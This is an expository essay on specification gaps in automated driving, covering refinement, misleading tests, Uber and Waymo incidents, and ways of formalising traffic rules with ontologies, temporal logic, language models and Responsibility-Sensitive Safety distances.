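The developers can reason only about T̄. They have no direct access to T† or T̃, although the gap between those two is what matters to pedestrians. Poddey and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who could sort every possible combination of purpose, context and realisation into perfectly valid or not, which would draw an exact boundary. Validation would then reduce to verification, because engineers could check a system against the boundary. But nobody can determine this boundary, and it would be too intricate to use.

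A longer specification brings developers closer to that boundary only up to a point. Each added detail leaves less room for interpretation but makes the model more complex, and complexity is itself a reason systems behave differently from what their developers expect. If a team added forty exceptions to the crossing rule, few of its members could predict how they would all interact. Poddey and colleagues therefore look for an optimum between what developers spell out and what they leave implicit, rather than aiming for a fully explicit specification. At this optimum, the system is free from unacceptable loss and can tolerate some wrong assumptions.

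### Why later refinement cannot restore a dropped situation

Engineers keep large projects manageable by working in layers. Each team starts from the result of the layer above and does not reconsider the whole world. The model at level *i* + 1 is derived only from the model at level *i*, so anything missing at level *i* is also missing from every level below it.

Suppose the vehicle-level specification of the crossing car covers only pedestrians in view of its sensors. The perception team derives a requirement to detect visible people at 40 metres, and the software team meets it. Both teams have done their jobs well, but their work does not cover the child behind the bus because nothing in their input refers to people out of view. The car needs a requirement to slow down where something blocks the view, since a better camera would not help. That requirement belongs in the vehicle-level specification,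 which omitted the situation.

An engineer further down may think of the child, but she has to send the question back up because she cannot solve it within the detector's requirements. ISO 21448 provides a loop back to the specification clause for this, but the loop starts only once somebody has noticed the problem. Poddey and colleagues point out that each layer the team goes back up makes some of its earlier validation work unusable, so they want a sound argument for every deduction before the next one begins. An overly broad permission is usually easier to correct, because a later step can still narrow it.

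In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues recommend adding refinement steps to ISO 26262. They argue that an autonomous vehicle's tasks are partly implicit, which makes it harder to show at each phase that the safety requirements are complete and correct, a problem they describe as an increasing semantic gap. Under Poddey and colleagues' analysis, extra steps would not bring back a lost situation. The steps could still make the loss easier to catch, because a reviewer comparing two similar documents has fewer assumptions to find than one comparing a safety goal with a software requirement.

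### Tests that share the design's blind spots

Testing can miss what the specification left out, because the people who design the tests usually work from the same model as the people who designed the car.

Suppose the developers assume that pedestrians who want to cross face the road. They write the requirements accordingly and set up 500 test runs in which the dummy always faces the road. The car passes every run. The team now has what looks like strong evidence that the car gives way to pedestrians, but the claim is false for anyone who steps out while looking back at a friend. Poddey and colleagues call this a *misleading argument* and consider it much worse than an unfounded one, in which evidence is weak or missing. A reviewer can at least see that evidence is missing, whereas more runs of the same kind would only increase everyone's confidence in the false claim.

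Tests and analyses based on the developers' model of a car can reveal a problem when the car behaves as they expect and that behaviour turns out to be unacceptable. They are not a reliable way to find behaviour that departs from the developers' expectations. An assumption monitor, which reports when a design assumption no longer holds, may detect such a departure from a minor incident. Without a monitor, the first sign of harmful behaviour may be a serious accident that the developers cannot explain with their own models.

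A car can also behave acceptably for reasons its developers have misunderstood. Suppose a car slows beside stopped buses because its map gives a lower speed at bus stops, but its developers believe the software is anticipating hidden pedestrians. The car passes every test at a bus stop but fails to slow for a coach that stops elsewhere. Poddey and colleagues are most concerned about such lucky cases when they lie close to the limit of what society tolerates. If that limit moves, the developers may wrongly conclude from their model that the change does not affect the car.

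Spanfelner and colleagues note that engineers can prove an implementation correct while the system still violates its safety goal, because the proof relies on an inadequate model of the environment. They recommend testing each part of a system on the actual output of the parts before it, including measurement errors, because no part will receive idealised data on the road. This helps with assumptions about sensors but less with assumptions about people, which a team can carry into its choice of recording sites and its labels as easily as into its requirements. Poddey and colleagues therefore want developers to state every assumption, find evidence for each one, and use checks from outside the model that do not share its limits. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often tests mislead developers in this way.

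### The wider "semantic gap" and its three causes

Burton and colleagues use "semantic gap" for the whole difference between intended and specified functionality. By "intended" they mean what people implicitly want, which Poddey and colleagues call the aimed purpose. This can confuse readers who know the standards, because ISO 21448 equates "intended" with "specified", which leaves no gap between the two.

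Burton and colleagues' semantic gap is broader than Poddey and colleagues', which concerns language, and closer to the specification gap. It differs from the specification gap mainly in comparing people's aims with the document rather than with what happens on the road. Woodlief's *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* uses the term for the gap between a vehicle's requirements and its sensor data.

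Burton and colleagues give three causes. The first is a complex and unpredictable environment. Towns contain road users of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and the mix will change as new kinds of transport arrive. People will also adapt to automated vehicles. For example, if pedestrians learn that the car always stops at crossings, some may begin to step out without looking. The car's own behaviour would then invalidate an assumption that was true at release.

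The second cause is the system's own complexity. A car in town needs several kinds of sensor to offset one another's weaknesses, and software that interprets the scene and predicts what people will do. With machine learning, developers can supply examples of pedestrians instead of defining one, but they still have to show that the learned behaviour matches what people meant, which is difficult without a definition. Burton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trained component that gives an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign.

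The third cause is that the system takes over decisions from people, including decisions that used to require interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call human intuition and ethical judgement "non-specifiable". The weaker claim that nobody has yet specified them well would be enough for the argument.

Developers have most control over the first cause, because they can restrict the operational design domain (ODD). Burton and colleagues mention Level 3 systems that work only on certain stretches of motorway and do not overtake, and Level 4 systems confined to mapped parts of a city. They acknowledge that a car restricted in this way does less. The remaining streets are still an open context.

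Better behaviour can add to the problem. As Adler and Klaes explain, a safety function that adapts closely to its situation depends on many implicit assumptions. A mobile robot can use a simple emergency stop as its protection, but it then halts more often than it needs to. A robot that steers round people has to predict where each person is going and allow for anything that blocks its view. If its designers did not expect cyclists in the yard, it may carry out its evasive manoeuvre exactly as specified and still hit a cyclist.

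### Is this a problem for every specification?

An engineer could object that no specification is complete, so none of this is special to automated driving. Burton and colleagues partly agree, saying that checking whether a specification captures people's intent is already a general problem with complex systems.

Spanfelner and colleagues describe an airbag case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. The airbag was supposed to open in an accident, and its designers had used a certain acceleration as the sign of one. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened, which led to an accident. The specification was complete and the implementation was not at fault. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that if ISO 26262 excluded weaknesses of this kind, it would also have to exclude airbags and stability control to be consistent.

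Stated expectations leave room for interpretation mainly because a human driver used to do the interpreting. Nobody had to specify what a brake pedal should do when a police officer waves, because the driver looked at the officer and decided whether to press it. According to *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement*, the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 treated each item as complete in itself and left the driver responsible for everything outside the items.

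When a driver can see the road and handle what the specification leaves out, ISO 26262 can require an adequate item definition without explaining how to produce one. Poddey and colleagues think this may be appropriate for simple systems in a defined context. Without a driver, if the developers have not decided what the car should do when a traffic officer waves, its response depends on how the software happens to treat an unfamiliar figure in the road.

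This reply does not cover every case, because a driver cannot interpret anything for the airbag in the milliseconds before it opens. Rueß and Burton note that automatic emergency braking also has to react faster than a person can. Spanfelner and colleagues' paper contains a better answer for these functions, which is that the ambiguous region is small. Acceleration is a good guide to whether there has been an accident except in a narrow band around the threshold, so the ambiguity rarely matters in practice. They also consider the physical models behind antilock brakes and stability control complete enough for engineers to show that the design does not behave unsafely.

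Developers have no comparable model for recognising and predicting what people on a road will do. They have to rely on samples, and even thousands of hours of recorded driving cover only a small part of what can happen. The objection is right that incomplete specifications are normal, but an automated driving system (ADS) has much more to interpret and has to do so without a driver.

The objector can still answer that an incomplete specification may be good enough, and Poddey and colleagues would not disagree. A complete list is impossible because there are infinitely many features, but most of them don't affect whether a car should stop, and a valid system in their sense may involve some tolerated loss. The dispute is then over how much harm comes from the settings nobody wrote down, which depends on what happens on the road.

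## What have incidents on the road shown?

Much of the public evidence about such settings comes from the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and publishes its findings. A company that recalls vehicles there must also file a report with NHTSA describing the defect and the repair. In the recalls below, the company owns every car, so a recall means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

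### A pedestrian outside a crossing in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a modified Volvo running an experimental automated driving system (ADS), with a human operator behind the wheel.

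The sensors worked, and the radar registered Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* reported that the software first classed her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's lane. Any driver would expect people to sometimes cross a town road away from the crossings, but the investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

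The software did not calculate that the car might hit the pedestrian until 1.2 seconds before impact. Dent reported for Engadget that it then held off braking for one second so that it could work out another path or the operator could take over, which left about 0.2 seconds. The delay was part of the design, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. The operator therefore had to handle any last-moment emergency, and she did not prevent the crash.

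Uber changed the system extensively after the crash. According to PowerNation's *NTSB Says Uber's Self Driving Vehicle Had No Way Detect Jaywalking Pedestrians*, the new software would have detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds, or 289 feet (88 metres), before impact. "Detected" presumably means "recognised as a pedestrian", since the old car's radar had registered her earlier. The two figures imply a speed of about 70 km/h. A car at that speed needs about 34 metres to stop, assuming the brakes and half-second reaction time from the hidden-child example in the previous section, so 88 metres would have been ample. But this crash is an easy test for software that engineers rewrote because of it, and passing is little evidence that the software would detect other people who cross in unusual places.

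### Driving on past a stopped school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to do this and also to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how these two aims conflicted.

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After that, when a Waymo car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes concluded that the car was in the bus's way and moved it to clear the road while the bus's stop arm was still out. In the first such event that Waymo identified, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all from between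 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

The feature for keeping out of the way of buses was older than the August release, so the conflict had presumably been in the design for some time. It did no harm as long as the prediction software rarely classified a waiting car as an obstacle. A test of the old version would have shown cars stopping correctly, but that result depended on how the software classified waiting cars, which the next update could change.

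Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to give staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way. Also in November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and afternoon until it could guarantee compliance, but Waymo disagreed. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

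One of the later events had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, covers the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash. Ranking one rule above another could not have prevented the Waymo car from passing the bus, because it acted on a wrong answer about whether the rule applied.

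On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as noting that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to catch the car. The November update may well have removed the conflict it was written for, but cars continued to pass school buses after it.

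### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads. Most people would want a driverless car to stop or turn back. Waymo does not explain why the system only slowed the car. Stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, so someone may have weighed that risk against the risk of driving into the water.

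Waymo's first repair, made the same day, restricted where the cars could drive but did not change how they behaved in water. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, which amounts to narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed on 6 May, and NHTSA asked it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

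The restriction did not hold for long. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). A weather-based ODD limit works only if the company knows which areas are flooded before its cars reach them.

### Closed freeway lanes

The longest series of repairs concerns road works. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. One passenger told CBS News that on a ride that month, the car sped up past construction signs and lights,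 and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A human driver might also swerve away from a hazard, but would normally treat a row of cones as a barrier.

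Waymo paused freeway service on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June it rolled out an update that improved recognition of construction zones and ranked them above other freeway hazards. The update also made cars slow down when the software detected that they might be in a construction zone, which limits the harm when recognition comes late. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

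The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's account of a later recall filing, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, but these may be the three incidents that AutoSpies lists for 9 November.

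California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May events. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. On 20 November it announced a new recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The June software update did not solve the problem, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it helped without knowing how many closures the cars met before and after it.

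### Police officers and emergency crews

The incident behind Waymo's other recall of 20 November, which covered the same 4,488 vehicles, closely resembles the police-officer example in the previous section. According to AutoSpies, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection on 8 May 2026, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

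The system could evidently recognise an officer and obey a signal. People also expect the instruction to last until the officer changes it, even if the officer goes out of view. Drivers find this so obvious that an engineer could easily leave it out of a requirement such as "stop when an officer signals stop". Waymo sent out updates between mid-September and early November, so the fleet ran without them for at least four months after the crash. It is too soon to say whether the updates work.

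Another encounter with the police helped bring about California's freeway ban. In early November, highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which they drive in front of traffic to slow it down. A Waymo car tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. Two months of road tests with ordinary emergency vehicles might never produce this situation, because a patrol car in a traffic break is neither parked at a scene nor trying to get past.

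Robotaxis also still get in the way of emergency crews, as in the San Francisco cases that Koopman and Widen describe. After Waymo's June recall, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison called on companies to fix this. Arriving crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", he told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. California has set time limits that address part of the problem. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, a company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can mark an area that its cars must leave or avoid within two minutes. The two-minute rule helps only after an official has found time to mark the area, so it doesn't specify how a car should behave when the first fire engine arrives.

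### Was the rule missing or misapplied?

None of the published accounts of these incidents mentions a broken part. Classifying the incidents further depends on the companies' written requirements, which outsiders mostly have to infer.

| Incident | State of the rule | Likely classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Missing: the design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere | Insufficiency of specification, with a performance insufficiency in classifying the pedestrian | High for the first, moderate for the second |
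| School buses, autumn 2025 | Present, but another rule overrode it | Insufficiency of specification, or a systematic fault if a written ranking already existed | High for the mechanism, low for the label |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Present, but a remote assistant wrongly said it did not apply | Mixture of uncertain perception, human error and a weak procedure | Low while the investigation is open |
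| Flooded roads | Present, but too weak: slow down instead of stop | Probably an insufficiency of specification | Moderate |
| Construction zones | Present, but ranked too low or not triggered | Mixture of specification and performance insufficiencies | High that it is mixed, low for the shares |
| Officer's hand signal | Present, but lapsed when the officer was out of view | Either kind of insufficiency | Low |

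Tempe is the oldest case and the only one that clearly involved a missing rule. In the Waymo cases, the company had usually anticipated the situation. Its engineers knew about school buses, flood water, cones and police officers, and the cars had some response to each. The errors were in ranking one response against another, judging that a response applied, or setting how long it lasted, so adding situations to a list would not have helped much.

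The school-bus case shows that a failure can be hard to classify even when its mechanism is known. If Waymo's requirements already gave stopping for a school bus priority over keeping traffic moving, the August release contained a systematic fault. If nobody had ranked the two, the specification was insufficient. Waymo's description of its repair is consistent with both explanations. The distinction matters for prevention because a regression test against the existing requirements could have caught the fault, while finding the missing ranking would have required someone to ask what happens when both rules apply.

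It is unclear how much information the system had about the flood water, which Waymo calls "potentially untraversable". If the sensors could not measure its depth, slowing down may have been a compromise made under uncertainty, and the weakness was partly in perception. A rule to stop whenever depth is unknown would avoid the danger but would also make cars stop at puddles.

### Limits of the public record

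These cases reached the public partly by accident. The Austin bus of 12 January carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and a widely shared video drew attention to the I-280 encounter. A school district without such cameras might report no incidents even with the same cars on its streets. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Koopman asks how many other quick fixes have gone out without a recall or a news story. His question gains some force from the school-bus case, in which Waymo decided on its software fix on 30 October and on the recall only on 2 December. Nearly all the recent cases also involve Waymo, which runs by far the most robotaxis in the country, so they provide little evidence about whether its rivals do better.

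The recall reports are the companies' own accounts. In the school-bus, flood and construction filings, Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field empty, though it explained some causes elsewhere in the forms. None of the filings includes the requirements the software was supposed to meet.

Counts of the school bus incidents differ, but they cover different periods and count different things. They include Waymo's 12 citations, 24 violations recorded by the Austin school district and six more recorded by schools in Atlanta. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin and marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

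The 12 citations also can't be converted into a useful rate, because neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published how many times a Waymo car met a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, so the citations fell within roughly 14 million miles of driving, but most of those miles had no school bus in sight.

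## Can required driving behaviour be written as rules?

Precise rules could prevent some of the errors seen in the Waymo incidents by stating when each response applies and which one comes first. Traffic law is the obvious source of such rules, but legislators wrote it for people. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, point out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in the UK's Highway Code would leave the text just as imprecise.

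Engineers have four main ways to make such rules precise: an ontology of facts and manoeuvres, formulas in temporal logic, calculated safety distances, and ranked lists of rules. Each lets a computer check some behaviour, but requires someone to settle a definition, a number or a ranking that the law leaves open.

### From a paragraph of law to a manoeuvre

Salem and colleagues' Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis starts from *norm behaviour*, which is what law, society and ethics demand in general, including demands that conflict. Developers resolve these conflicts to define *target behaviour*, which is what the vehicle should do in one particular scenario, and record every assumption they make along the way.

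The worked example is the German crossing mentioned earlier, in two scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian uses the marked area. In the second, the pedestrian crosses between the approaching car and the markings. The analysis goes as follows:

1. The team asks what § 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) requires of the driver. The answer is to give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use the crossing. An administrative guideline specifies the road marking and the blue sign that indicate a crossing, but the team has to supply its own test for intention. It assumes that a pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it.
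2. The team describes the scene in an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. One ontology contains the surroundings, such as lanes, signs and road users. Another contains facts, manoeuvres and their legal sources. A grid of 12 zones around the car links the two.
3. The team writes rules that lead from facts to manoeuvres. If the car is near a crossing and has detected the marking and the sign, there is a valid crossing. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian near it, the pedestrian intends to cross. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car keeps its lane and stops.
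4. A program called a reasoner applies the rules, checks them for contradictions and lists the permitted manoeuvres. Experts then judge whether these manoeuvres are right.

In the first scenario, the reasoner permitted only stopping. In the second, its output was to continue at the desired speed, and the car would have hit the pedestrian. The legal analysis required the car to stop in both scenarios because it treated both pedestrians as near the crossing. In the formal rules, however, "near" meant the zone next to the crossing, and the second pedestrian was in a different zone. This change in meaning between the legal text and the code is a semantic gap in Poddey and colleagues' sense. The reasoner could not detect it because the rules did not contradict each other.

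Salem and colleagues repaired the rules by removing the exact location, so that any pedestrian in the scene counts as intending to cross. They cite German court decisions that in some cases allowed people to cross outside the markings. A car following the repaired rules stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people waiting for a bus. To avoid this, the rules would need further facts, such as the pedestrian's posture.

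The method's main benefit is traceability. If the car stops unnecessarily, an engineer can trace the manoeuvre back to the assumption about "near" and then to § 26. The team also found that graphs of the facts helped engineers and lawyers discuss the rules. But the reasoner checks only consistency. It does not treat an unstated fact as false, so it cannot detect what the developers forgot to state. Salem and colleagues do not claim that their formal rules guarantee legal compliance, since German legal scholars do not generally accept that law can be formalised. They built both scenarios by hand from a small part of the StVO and have not tested whether the method scales to a whole town.

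### Using risk to decide which omissions matter

Every specification omits something, so developers need to know which omissions are dangerous enough to fix. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop for deciding this. Developers identify hazards, estimate the risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. If the risk is too high, they set a safety goal, change the specification and start again. The loop requires an explicit risk estimate, whereas an ASIL under ISO 26262 prescribes measures without specifying how much risk they remove.

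The loop has two rounds. In the first, the developers assume that the car does exactly what the specification requires and ask whether that behaviour is itself hazardous. In the second, they add the risk from deviations, such as the car stopping late or not at all. The sum has to stay below the accepted level:

*risk from specified behaviour + risk from deviations < accepted risk*

They illustrate the first round with the same crossing and invented figures for the vehicles. A fleet of 1,000 automated vans operates in Berlin. Each van drives 22 hours a day and has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crossings, and one in 3,000 of these events is fatal. This gives one death a year in about 8 million operating hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

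For comparison, Salem and colleagues count one pedestrian killed at a crossing in Berlin from 2006 to 2011. At about 359 million hours of driving a year, that is 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour of human driving. (The paper's annual mileage is a thousand times too small for this result, presumably because of a misprint.) The imaginary vans are about 270 times as dangerous, so they fail the criterion that automated driving should carry less risk than human driving. The resulting requirement is that the car reliably detects whether pedestrians at a crossing intend to cross.

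The benchmark rests on a single death, so a second death would have doubled it. The researchers found the missing requirement by moving the pedestrian and asking what the rules would do. They used the calculation only to judge whether the gap was worth closing, so a scenario that nobody thinks of gets no risk estimate. The new requirement also contains the word "reliably", which somebody has to turn into a requirement on the car's perception.

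### A give-way rule in temporal logic

The ontology describes a scene at one moment, but many traffic rules depend on the order and duration of events. Temporal logic adds the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Metric temporal logic also attaches time intervals to these operators. If the unit is seconds, F[0,3] means "at some point within the next three seconds".

The following formula is one way to write the duty to give way at a crossing:

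*G( approaching(car) ∧ intends(person) → ( ¬on(car) U clear(person) ) )*

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". The formula means that whenever the car is approaching the crossing and a person intends to cross, the car must stay off the crossing until the person is clear of it. A computer can check this against a recorded drive and report the exact moment of a violation, but only after someone has defined the four terms in brackets. The numbers below are illustrative and assume a car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of half a second.

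| Term | Possible definition | Effect of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Less than 30 m from the crossing | The car may have to brake at 4.2 m/s². A limit of 50 m would allow gentler braking at 2.2 m/s². |
| Intends to cross | Within 1 m of the kerb and walking towards it | Someone walking at 1.5 m/s qualifies only 0.7 seconds before reaching the kerb, and the car covers 9 m in that time. |
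| Clear | Out of the car's lane | The car can leave about 2.3 seconds earlier than if the person had to cross another 3.5 m lane first. |

The StVO contains none of these numbers. A pedestrian's intention is especially hard to define because it depends partly on what the car does. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), a study of communication between drivers and pedestrians, found that looking towards traffic is a strong sign of wanting to cross, but that people who do so do not always cross. Where there was no traffic signal, most pedestrians in the study crossed if the driver slowed down or stopped, but some waved the driver on. Under the formula above, a pedestrian who waves the car on and stays at the kerb might never count as "clear", so the car would have to wait indefinitely.

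Published formalisations involve similar choices. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project on the German rule that a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone behind. The researchers first had to give "endangered" a precise meaning, a step they called concretisation. In *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), two cars arrive at a junction "at the same time" if both have a waiting time of zero. Drivers would probably also use that phrase for cars that arrived a fifth of a second apart.

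The structure of a formula can also change what a rule requires. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) contains a version of Rule 170 of the Highway Code, under which a car must give way if it is watching a road user who is crossing. This formula alone imposes no duty on a car that is not watching, so a second formula would have to require the car to look.

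Logic works best for traffic laws that already resemble a table. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give each German traffic sign a priority number for each direction of travel. A car going straight ahead on a priority road has priority 5, a car at a give-way sign has 2 and a car at a stop sign has 1. The car with the higher number goes first. They based the rules on the StVO, court decisions and lawyers' comments, and evaluated them on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users.

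To keep the paper short, Maierhofer and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists, crossings and police signals, and assumed the car has a clear view. These features made the crossing rule discussed earlier hard to interpret. Adding them would take more than extra formulas, because the rules would then depend on what people intend. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) similarly describes right of way as challenging because other road users' behaviour is uncertain.

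Even with a settled formula, the car must still act under uncertainty. In *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), a simulated car has to stay off a crossing while a pedestrian is on it and must eventually reach its destination. The researchers set the penalty for hitting the pedestrian at 8 and varied how much risk the car could accept. With limits of 0.1, 1 and 5, the car stopped progressively closer to the crossing. With a limit of 10, it ignored the risk and hit the pedestrian. The formula was the same in every run, so the risk limit alone explains the difference in behaviour. The researchers also found that adjusting this limit was not enough to produce reasonable behaviour in harder cases, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

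Salem and colleagues object that translating traffic law directly into formulas hides assumptions, even though ISO 21448 requires a traceable specification. This criticism is fair for formulas published without their reasoning, but it doesn't apply to temporal logic itself, because a team could record the source of each threshold next to the formula. Salem and colleagues themselves suggest combining temporal logic with their ontology.

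### Language models as translators

Experts need a lot of time to write formal rules and have to revise them whenever the law changes. Several groups therefore use large language models to translate traffic law into formal rules. TR2MTL, one of the systems covered in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to turn rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into metric temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes translating traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, in four stages.

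A translator also has to know when a rule applies. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions. They asked a language model to label each provision with the relevant scenarios from a hierarchy of 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". Without extra training or reference material, the model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. It often added "crosswalk" to provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights, probably because the two tend to occur together on roads.

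Jian and colleagues then trained a short machine-readable prompt for each tag. The model still found 95% of the correct tags, and the share of assigned tags that were correct rose to 76%. The method scored 0.80 on F1, a combined score with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. About one assigned tag in four was still wrong, and in a car a wrong tag could trigger a rule that does not apply, such as a work-zone speed limit on an open road. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so they are weak evidence about what the strongest current models can do.

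The researchers also had the model derive driving requirements for 896 distinct combinations of scenario features. They report accuracy gains of 37% for things a car must do and 38% for things it must not do. These scores compare the model's wording with requirements written by people, so they measure how closely the model reproduces an expert's interpretation, not whether that interpretation leads to good driving.

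Translation by a language model makes rules easier to produce and update, but it does not supply the missing thresholds. A model can translate "foreseeably intends to cross" into the predicate *intends(person)*, which someone must still define. If it inserts "within 1 m of the kerb", the number has no more legal authority than one an engineer chose, and a reviewer may find it harder to trace.

### Safe distances under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

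Physics can replace some vague words with a calculation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a precise interpretation of the duty of reasonable care. Sogokon and colleagues list its five rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
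- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if this is possible without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes:

*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B*

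Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *w* the front car's. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at *B* at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

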